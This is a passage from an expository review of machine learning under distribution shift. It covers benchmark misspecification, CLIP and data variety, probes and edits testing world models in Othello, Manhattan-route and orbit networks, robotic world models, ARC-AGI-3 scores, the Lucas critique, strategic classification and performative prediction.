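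In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks have this flaw. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed accuracy on the line. For better tests, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations.

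Some benchmark designers have even made a stable P(Y|X) a goal. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, 2023) presents an image benchmark and counts it as a strength that the benchmark has the lowest concept shift, or change in P(Y|X), of the datasets compared. A model that relies on shortcuts can still fail when concept shift is low. A picture of a cow on a beach should be labeled "cow" in any setting, so P(Y|X) stays the same even if cows stop appearing mostly on grass, but a model that uses grass to identify cows may get the label wrong. A model that can recognize what is in the picture needs no other information to label it correctly.

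Whether "misspecified" is the right word depends on the purpose of the test. If a hospital wants to know whether a model will work at a nearby hospital, it should test a mild, realistic shift. But a good result on that test is no evidence that the model has avoided shortcuts, and we can't conclude that a causal method is useless if it does no better.

Averages can also hide the harm. Suppose 800 of 1,000 unfamiliar pictures show animals in daylight, as in training, and 200 show them at night. An old model gets 80% of the daylight pictures right and 50% of the night ones. A new model gets 92% and 40%. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to about 82%, so the new model looks more robust even though it does worse on the night pictures.

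Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. An algorithm then picked test examples so that the correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on the picked examples was as low as possible. The researchers measured the final correlations on models that the algorithm had not used. This table gives the largest groups on which better models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

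| Unfamiliar test data | Examples | Largest such group |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Wildlife pictures from a new camera | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. Random groups of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, so the reversal does not come from using fewer examples. The selected X-rays are also not simply the hardest cases, because the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong.

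The results are striking, but the algorithm searched for this pattern and had access to the right answers. Another hospital might never receive patients in these proportions. It is also hard to say what the members of each group have in common. In the X-ray data, only 68% of the selected patients had certain conditions of the lining of the lung, compared with 61% of all patients. When the researchers asked AI models to describe the groups in other datasets, the descriptions were inconsistent. Salaudeen and colleagues claim in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, but in the conference abstract they claim only that it "can be" one. The weaker claim seems right, and it is enough to make the average a poor guide for the patients in the group.

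### How often the relation itself changes

Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong measured how often the trouble comes from a change in P(Y|X). They mostly used tabular data from the US census, with models trained in one place and used in another. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, explains how one can divide a loss of performance into parts. The method finds the kinds of people who are common in both places by training a classifier to tell the two places apart and giving most weight to the people it is unsure about. It then compares the model's error in four situations. With invented numbers for a model that moves from California to Puerto Rico, these might be:

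- all Californians: 10%
- Californians of the shared kind: 12%
- Puerto Ricans of the shared kind: 22%
- all Puerto Ricans: 25%

The first step, from 10% to 12%, and the last, from 22% to 25%, are due to differences in the mix of people. The middle step, from 12% to 22%, compares similar people in two places, so its ten points come from a change in P(Y|X). That change would account for two thirds of the total loss.

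A change in P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, was the main reason for the drop in 80% of the 169 pairs of places where performance fell significantly. This figure excludes pairs without a significant drop, and census data may not be typical. Models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data often follows a linear relationship, known as "accuracy on the line", but this did not hold when changes in P(Y|X) were strong. The researchers concluded that many standard benchmarks, including tabular ones, mainly contain shifts in the inputs, X.

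That does not support the causal methods, because Namkoong reports that existing robust algorithms gave no consistent improvement on these data either. He and his colleagues also analysed 10,000 models trained to do well in an invented worst case. These worst cases did not resemble the real places, and the choice between decision trees, linear models and neural networks mattered more than how the designers had defined the worst case.

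Collecting another feature helped more. Recorded features relate to income differently in California and Puerto Rico, mainly in occupations that require language skills, and the two places have different official languages. Adding language to the Californian data improved the model's performance in Puerto Rico. As in the polo shirt example, missing context caused the concept shift, and recording it removed some of the problem. Someone still had to realise that language was missing, which takes some understanding of what determines people's incomes.

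### Broad data and CLIP

Namkoong adds that larger training sets have provided robustness in image recognition, while no special algorithm has. The best-known example is CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, using a training method that doesn't explicitly refer to causes or environments. It classifies a picture by choosing the text that fits it best. Alec Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP got 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP got 60% right and the standard network got 25%.

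Alex Fang and colleagues investigated in 2022 whether this came from the captions, the amount of data or its variety, and found that variety was the main reason. Variety might help by making shortcuts less reliable. If cows in the training pictures also appear on beaches, in kitchens and in cartoons, grass no longer predicts them well, so ordinary training is more likely to teach the model what cows look like. IRM tries to get the same effect with a penalty.

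However, the variety has to be of the right kind. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, in experiments with the coloured digits, adding an environment where the colour matched the label slightly less often than before did little to improve accuracy in the environment where the relation was reversed. Adding another environment with the reversed relation brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

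*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates variety from quantity more directly. These models learn a new table from labelled examples in their input, like the PFNs mentioned earlier. The researchers used the same training table throughout and changed only the number of prediction tasks they made from it, by varying which column was the target and which of the others were hidden. A table with three columns gives nine tasks, and one with 20 columns gives more than ten million. Models trained on five tasks did barely better than chance on other datasets, while those trained on tens of thousands did well. But they were given labelled examples from each new table, which a model facing an unannounced shift does not have.

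CLIP may have succeeded because sketches were already familiar to it, since the web is full of them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training sets cover so many domains that they may include those of the test. Older benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. PACS is too small to train a network from scratch, so researchers start from a pretrained one, and Yu (2024) cautions in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that pretraining can leak information about the test data.

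Two experiments tested the explanation by removing training data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures, until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are. When they retrained CLIP on what was left, its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies were not the main reason for its success. In a later study, they removed entire styles, leaving only natural photographs, and a large part of CLIP's advantage on drawings and other renditions disappeared.

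These findings are consistent, because CLIP needs sketches in its training data but doesn't need near-copies of the test sketches. Broad data therefore helps mostly by making fewer things unfamiliar, which is very useful and may be enough for many applications. It should help much less with conditions that nobody has photographed yet.

It is hard to tell whether models like CLIP avoid shortcuts. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on their selected groups, the models that were more accurate on the "familiar" data also tended to do better on the groups, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the test may not have involved a shift from familiar to new data. If the models had trained on these public datasets, all the data were familiar, and if they hadn't, all the data were new.

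Kirk and Krueger's argument still applies where the data leave out the context. For example, training the income model on a million more Californians would not have improved it in Puerto Rico if the data still had no column for language.

### Which shifts each result covers

The theorem about robust agents assumes low regret after every local intervention on every variable, and after every mixture of those interventions. For a thermometer, they include making it stick, making it read backwards and holding it over a candle. Nastl and Hardt tested models on one division into environments per task, and DomainBed tests a model on one new environment at a time. An agent can do well on so few environments by relying on relations that happen to hold in all of them, so the success of ordinary training on these tests is compatible with the theorem. That success also tells us very little about whether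 the trained models have learned any causes.

The theorem also doesn't favour IRM or any other method. It concerns what a robust agent has learned, and the agent might have learned this through ordinary training on sufficiently varied data.

Causal knowledge should help when the shift is large and there is little data from the new conditions. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulations with 10 or 20 variables. Its causal models predict each variable only from its direct causes, so after an intervention on one variable, only the part that predicts that variable needs retraining. With small training sets, these models predicted better after unseen interventions than models that used every variable, and they adapted faster. The advantage was greater when each variable had few causes. But the simulations supplied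 the right variables and had no hidden ones, conditions that real data rarely meet.

Kostin and colleagues worked out how much a few labelled examples from the new conditions can add. Suppose that an engineer has several candidate models, such as one that uses only the heater and one that also uses the thermometer, and does not know which relations have changed. For linear models and with plenty of old data, they prove that the number of new labelled examples needed to exploit the best candidate is roughly

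log(number of candidates) / (difference in error between the best candidate and the next)

No algorithm can reliably tell the two models apart with far fewer examples. A large shift makes the difference between their errors large, so a few examples are enough. If the thermometer's error variance rises to 9, the models have errors of 1 and 2.5, and the engineer will soon notice. If it rises to 3.2, the errors are 1 and 1.05. Telling the models apart then takes about 30 times as many examples, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

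Learning a linear model with 50 features from scratch, to within 0.01 of the lowest possible error, takes on the order of 5,000 examples. Choosing a model from a list of candidates takes on the order of 50, if the candidates are suitable and the difference between them is large enough. The engineer needs to know only enough of the causal graph to put a good model on the list.

Nastl and Hardt name a few real tasks where causal methods may still prove useful. One is predicting which pneumonia patients will die. In the 1990s researchers trained models on hospital records to do this, and at least one model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more intensively. The pattern would have held at any other hospital with the same policy, so using it would have improved a model's score on a benchmark made from such hospitals.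 But the researchers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, and asthma patients sent home would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

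## Whether trained models contain and use world models

Researchers test whether a network has an internal model of the world by looking inside it or by giving it tasks that should be easy only with a coherent model. These tests are needed because neither good results in new environments nor the theorems about robust agents show whether a network has such a model.

### Probes and edits

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separately trained model that tries to read one variable from them. Suppose a network predicts a taxi's next turn from its earlier turns. Researchers can record the activations h at many points on many trips, note where the taxi was each time, and fit a formula such as

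estimated position = W h + b

to half of the records. If the formula also gives the right positions for the other half, the activations contain information about the taxi's position. A more flexible probe might do much of the work of calculating the position itself, so researchers usually repeat the test on an untrained network for comparison.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the variable. A probe could probably also recover the number of turns the taxi has made, even if that number has no effect on the prediction. Probes might also miss a variable that the network stores in a form the researchers did not think of.

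To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers keep the input fixed, change the activations until the probe reads a different value, and check whether the output changes to match. If they change the taxi's encoded position from one corner to another, a network that relies on position should now predict turns that are legal at the new corner. Such an edit is a causal intervention on a variable inside the network.

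A successful edit shows only that the variable matters for that output, and the network might rely on something else in a different task. Very large edits, such as those to Gemma's features for known and unknown names, are even weaker evidence.

### The Othello network

The best-known positive result, from 2022, concerns Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on randomly generated games, it almost always predicted a legal move.

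A small neural network used as a probe could read the state of the board from the activations, with errors on about 2% of the squares, compared with roughly a quarter for an untrained network. Simple linear probes did badly, which made the encoding look complicated. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of "black" or "white", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Those discs are black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so a linear probe for colour would have to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do.

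Li and colleagues then edited the activations to flip a disc and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of discrepancies from between two and three to about 0.1. Edits worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce.

No game in the training data could have contained these boards, so the network cannot have been recalling similar games. It must have computed its moves from something like a board, and that computation still worked outside the training distribution. But the shift was mild, because the squares, discs and rules stayed the same, and the researchers supplied the new board directly, so the network did not have to infer it from unfamiliar inputs.

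### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a network that passes the usual tests without having a coherent world model. They trained transformers on routes between Manhattan intersections, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under randomly varied distances, and a third from random walks.

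The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. All three almost always predicted a direction in which there was a street, and probes could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' activations.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show why predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

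They propose two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, the network should correctly identify which continuations are legal after one but not the other.

| Training data | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
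|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes, varied distances | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The middle test is strict. The network counts as allowing a step if it gives the step a probability above 1%, so 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another is a failure. But when the researchers tried to draw a map from the random-walk network's routes, it also contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips cannot explain this map, because a second one, drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

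The researchers tested the practical consequences by forcing detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal direction it had rated least likely. The destination could always still be reached. When the probability was 1%, the proportion of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. Judging from the size of the data set, its training routes averaged about 38 steps, and about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. The drop is therefore about as large as expected if a single detour usually made the route invalid.

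A person with a street map would plan a new route from the new corner. The network had learned what shortest routes look like, and a detour produces a sequence of moves that no shortest route contains.

The network trained on random walks complicates this explanation. Even when half of its choices were replaced with random legal directions, 97% of its routes were valid. Its internal map was badly flawed, yet it tolerated far more disruption than a taxi driver would face. Random walks contain many indirect routes, so detours were a much smaller distribution shift for this network. Varied training data made it robust without a fully coherent world model, as it did for CLIP on sketches.

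The two Othello networks from 2022 performed very differently on these tests, although they had looked similar on the older ones. The network trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when moves were forced. Since even the choice of training games makes such a difference, a single edit experiment cannot settle whether transformers in general have world models.

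### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton's laws also explained why, and applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

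They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. Its predictions were poor. To find out what rule they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

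The comparison is not entirely fair. The force depends on the planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from the path of a light planet around a heavy sun, and the comparison model received the masses directly. But the missing masses cannot be the whole explanation, because a network that used an average mass should still predict a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

It is also possible that the network contained the relevant quantities but the brief extra training failed to find them. Vafa and colleagues deliberately test how a network learns new tasks rather than what a probe could extract from it. That is arguably the more relevant test for adapting to a shift, because information that the system cannot use in a new task does not help it adapt.

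The researchers applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games and checked whether two games that reached the same board got the same prediction. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one. It also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still implied the right legal moves.

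This is consistent with the earlier experiments. Editing the board changed the predicted moves because the network used those parts of the board to predict moves. Tracking anything else would have done little to improve its predictions, so a task such as working out whether Black or White has more discs is harder for it than for someone who can picture the board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls it unclear why Newton's law did not emerge and looks for the reason in inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network that determine how it generalises from limited data. Earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite gives this explanation some support, because a different type of network did recover the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

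### Language models as simulators of text worlds

The networks in these experiments are small and learned from a single kind of sequence, whereas language models train on text that describes many actions and their consequences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that predicting the next word in such text can amount to predicting what an action will do.

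Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in text-only games. In ALFWorld, for example, a player types commands to do household tasks, and the game describes what happens. The language model had to produce the game's responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right response 65% of the time with only instructions and 77% of the time with three examples. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, reached 99.9% after training on 40,000 recorded games.

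Small errors could still add up over a long game. The researchers therefore had seven AI agents play inside the simulator, then replayed the agents' commands in the actual game to see whether they still achieved the goal. They also did this in homes that differed from those in the training data. The table gives averages for the Qwen simulator:

| Setting | Success when playing the actual game | Success of commands replayed from the simulator | Ratio |
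|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar homes | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Familiar rooms, new layout | 53.6% | 50.6% | 0.94 |
| New room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.6% | 0.96 |

The simulator could apply rules such as "you have to open a drawer before taking something out of it" to rooms it had never trained on, so it had clearly learned more than the layouts of its training rooms. However, it received a full description of each home at the start, including details that the players could not see. It did not have to infer the layout, so the test shows only whether rules transfer when the context is known.

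In WebShop, an online shop where the simulator had to make up search results, the ratio averaged only 0.67. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1 for players based on GPT-4o. A model can't work out what a particular shop has in stock from a general understanding of how shops work.

Unfamiliar behaviour caused more problems than unfamiliar rooms. In a science game, a simulator trained only on games played by GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which made moves that GPT-4o would rarely make. Training on the same number of games from four different players, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81.

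Li and colleagues conclude that language models have "internal latent dynamics". They tested the models' outputs and did not probe or edit the networks, but a simulator that correctly predicts the effects of actions in new rooms is a world model in a useful sense, whatever its internal structure. They also let agents in WebShop, where a purchase ends the game, use the simulator to check whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%. With up to 50 checks, it rose only to 26%, possibly because repeated checking led the agent into situations that the simulator predicted less well.

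### Explicit world models under shift

Some robotics researchers train a world model directly. They train a network to predict what the camera will show, or a compressed version of it, after a given action. A planner then tries many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Such a system certainly contains and uses a world model, so it is a good test of whether having one is enough to adapt to distribution shift.

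Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested such systems on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small round agent has to push a T-shaped block into position. They changed one visual feature at a time. The table gives success rates for three world models:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
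| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |

LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time in the paper's standard test, so even the unchanged version of this test was evidently harder. The background colour has no effect on how a block moves, but changing it greatly reduced the success rates of the first two models. DINO-WM, which uses features from a network pretrained on a huge variety of images, had a success rate that barely fell when the block's colour changed, though its baseline of 20% left little room for a drop.

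In some of its tests, *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ruled out poor vision as the cause of these failures by giving models the true positions of all objects instead of images. It also avoided unfamiliar objects and actions. Each new task combined familiar positions and movements in ways that were rare in training. For instance, a model trained on Push-T had to help the agent reach a location without touching the block.

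With the true positions, planning generally worked as well as before when the agent moved through free space, but it got worse in every task that required pushing or carrying something. Prediction errors in those tasks were often ten to a thousand times larger than in the original task.

Part of the problem is how the training data arise. Experts who want to push a block nearly always move towards it. A model can then predict "the agent gets closer to the block" and be right in almost every recorded case, while ignoring the action it has been told about. Its predictions describe what experts do at that point:

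P(next state | state) = Σ_a P(next state | state, a) × P(expert does a | state)

A planner needs the first factor on the right, the effect of each particular action, including actions no expert would choose. The hospital records posed the same difficulty, because doctors' habits were mixed up with the effect of the drug. When Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded actions with others, the models' predictions changed less in situations where experts nearly always did the same thing. They caution that a prediction with low sensitivity to the action can still be correct, but low sensitivity is what one would expect from a model that makes only partial use of the action.

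A model may not need to record every combination, which would be impossible. Suppose that the agent and the block can each be in 100 places and the agent has four moves, giving 40,000 combinations. As long as the agent does not touch the block, its next position depends only on its current position and its move, which have 400 combinations. A model that has learned this can handle the other 39,600 without having seen them. Nam and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided that the model has learned the right mechanisms. When the agent touches the block, more variables matter at once, which may be why tasks involving contact were so much harder.

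Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee good planning. In one of their navigation tasks, the image-based models predicted the new routes better than the old ones but planned worse on the new ones. Maes and colleagues similarly found that a model's average prediction error was a poor indicator of whether a plan would succeed. An error about the moment when the agent touches the block can ruin a plan, while a larger error about empty space may not matter.

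Planning can make the errors worse. A planner picks the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick one whose outcome the model overestimates. Maes and colleagues suspect this happened with one method that succeeded only 12% of the time on Push-T when trained on fixed recordings. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planning agents that generate target situations pursue them even when they are unreachable. Adding a component that learns to reject such targets improved several kinds of agent. Brooks's warning about robots that rely on their models more than on the world also applies here, although the remedy in this case was to check the model better rather than remove it.

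### ARC-AGI-3

In all of these tests, someone told the system the goal or trained it on the same rules beforehand. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides neither instructions nor prior training on the rules. A player has to act to find out what each control does, what the objects on the screen do, and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error lowers it.

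People can solve all of the games. The foundation's publications from 2026 give these best scores for AI models on games that it does not publish:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April (revised paper) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

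A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats its score as the one to use for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, which is the record of the game so far that the model can use. Both of Astra's scores date from the same day, so the gap between them does not reflect progress over time. It suggests that Astra lost many points under the Standard harness because it kept poor track of what had already happened, not because it could not understand the rules.

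These scores are evidence against the argument, made in the spring, that such models cannot work out unfamiliar rules. A player that wins in few moves must be choosing its moves based on what earlier moves did, so its choices carry information about the game's rules. This is good evidence that the player acquired a behavioural model while playing.

A score on new games is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. The model might represent the game in its activations, as the Othello network represents the board, or it might write down hypotheses about the rules and consult them. The score does not distinguish between these cases. Researchers could test the second possibility by changing a rule in the written notes and seeing whether the next moves follow the altered rule. The score also does not show how much the developers trained the model on similar games. Such training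 would make the style of the puzzles familiar even if each game was new.

A winning player may also have learned only the rules it needed to win. The detours in Manhattan and the new goals in AnyGoal suggest a stricter test, in which the player masters a game and then, under the same rules, has to reach a position it had no reason to visit when pursuing the original goal.

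## Predicting people who change their behaviour in response

People have aims, and when they find out how a bank or a government treats them, they may change what they do. This creates a distribution shift for a model trained on their earlier behaviour, even if nothing else has changed. The rules of Othello, by contrast, stay the same whatever move a network predicts.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic statement of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time compared policies using statistical models of the economy. Economists used past data to estimate relations such as how much people spend at each income level, then calculated what would happen under a new policy if those relations stayed the same.

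Lucas argued that the fitted relations would not stay the same under a new policy. They summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people want and expect. A new policy changes what people can reasonably expect, so they decide differently and the old relations no longer hold.

Suppose people spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save whatever looks temporary. In the past, half of the variation in income was lasting and half was temporary, so an economist who fits spending to income finds that people spend 45 out of every extra 100. The government then announces a permanent supplement of 100 a month. The fitted relation predicts that people will spend an extra 45 a month, but they spend 90. If the government instead announces a single payment of 100, the prediction is still 45, but people spend almost nothing.

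The errors can be large. Lucas looked at a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms expect the credit to be permanent. But governments often offer one for a limited time, which gives firms a reason to buy now instead of later. Lucas calculated, as a rough figure, that if a credit typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, switching it on raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as it would if they expected the credit to be permanent.

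The critique also complicates the earlier account of interventions. In the hospital example, changing who gets the drug didn't change the other factors. When the factors are people's decisions, an intervention on one can change the others, because people notice it and respond. A causal model can account for this only if it includes what people expect.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept refitting them to recent data, so the estimates followed people's behaviour as it drifted. He objected to using the models to compare policies that nobody had tried. Keynesian economists questioned whether his critique explained much of the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s. Lucas showed that a relation can change with policy, but economists have to measure how much it changes in each case.

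### A loan score that applicants learn to raise

Lenders in Kenya and other countries offer small loans by phone and use machine learning to score applicants' credit from how they use their phones. Borrowers adapt to this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts.

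In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay a loan and 500 would not. The lender finds that 80% of the first group have a certain sum in a savings account, compared with 20% of the second. So 80% of the applicants with savings would repay, and the lender decides to approve exactly those applicants.

Once the rule becomes known, people without savings can borrow the sum from a moneylender for a week. The cost of doing so is spread evenly between 0 and 100 shillings across these people and is unrelated to whether they would repay. They borrow the sum if the loan is worth more to them than this cost.

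| Value of the loan to an applicant | With savings, would repay | With savings, would default | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the rule | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 25 shillings | 425 | 200 | 68% |
| 50 shillings | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| 100 shillings or more | 500 | 500 | 50% |

In the last row, savings carry no information at all. This is a concept shift, and the lender caused it by using the model.

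The lender cannot use its old records to predict which row will occur, because they are the same in every row. To forecast the repayment rate, it has to know what applicants want, whether they know the rule, and how much it costs them to fake savings. It also has to redo the forecast whenever it changes the loan. If it raises the loan's value to applicants from 25 shillings to 50, the repayment rate falls from 68% to 60%, although the applicants are the same people.

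*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats this situation as a game in which one side chooses a classifier and the people it classifies then respond. A lender that anticipates the response can, for example, require a sum so large that faking it costs more than the loan is worth.

Gaming does not always make a score less informative. In the model that Björkegren and colleagues use, each extra unit of some behaviour earns a person a reward β, and changing the behaviour by d units costs c d²/2. The best change is then

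d = β / c

If β is 10 and c is 2 for every applicant, they all move up by 5 units and the lender can subtract 5. The harm comes from differences in cost, because someone with a c of 0.5 moves up by 20 and overtakes people who are more likely to repay. Gaming even helps the lender if it is the reliable borrowers who find the change easy. In the example, if all the reliable applicants without savings obtained them and none of the others did, the repayment rate would rise to 83%.

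### Measuring what it costs to game a score

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it is for people to change different behaviours in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour, such as making more calls, and measured how much they changed it. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The average length of calls was also easier to change than the variation in their length.

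The researchers used these costs to build a model that relies less on behaviours that are easy to change. Then they offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, say, a high earner. Revealing how the app made its decisions reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, but that of the new model by only about 8%. (These are the figures from 2020. The researchers have since revised the study as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).)

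This is good evidence that it helps to know how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, though no actual loans were at stake. The researchers also knew what participants were aiming for, because they had created that aim by offering money. The method does not cover changes in behaviour that affect the outcome, such as saving that makes a person better able to repay.

### Retraining without a model of motives

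A lender could instead wait for people to respond, retrain its model on the new data, and repeat until the model stops changing. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

For example, a bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and the higher interest makes more borrowers default. Suppose that

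actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The bank first predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, but 15% do. It retrains and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 18.75%, then 19.4%, and approaches 20%. If the bank predicts 20%, then 20% default, so retraining leaves the prediction unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. A model θ* is stable if

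θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*)

In words, the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

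If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there, and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts none. Every prediction is then wrong, and the app switches between the two each time it is retrained.

The proof requires no information about why people respond, so the bank does not have to know whether its borrowers run out of money or stop caring. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between this approach and the others it surveys, which describe what people want. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to neural networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

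Motives still matter because they help determine ε. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, including their number of open credit lines. ε was large when features were easy to change. Retraining converged within a few rounds when changes were hard to make, but failed to converge when they were easy enough. So a lender can retrain without knowing how hard it is for applicants to change their features, but it may not know in advance whether retraining will converge.

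### Slow convergence and bad stable points

Even when retraining eventually succeeds, it can perform poorly until then. Björkegren and colleagues simulated people who could change three behaviours, one of which was very easy to change. They compared retraining on all the data so far with using a model that anticipates how people will respond. They chose the example to show how badly standard methods can fail.

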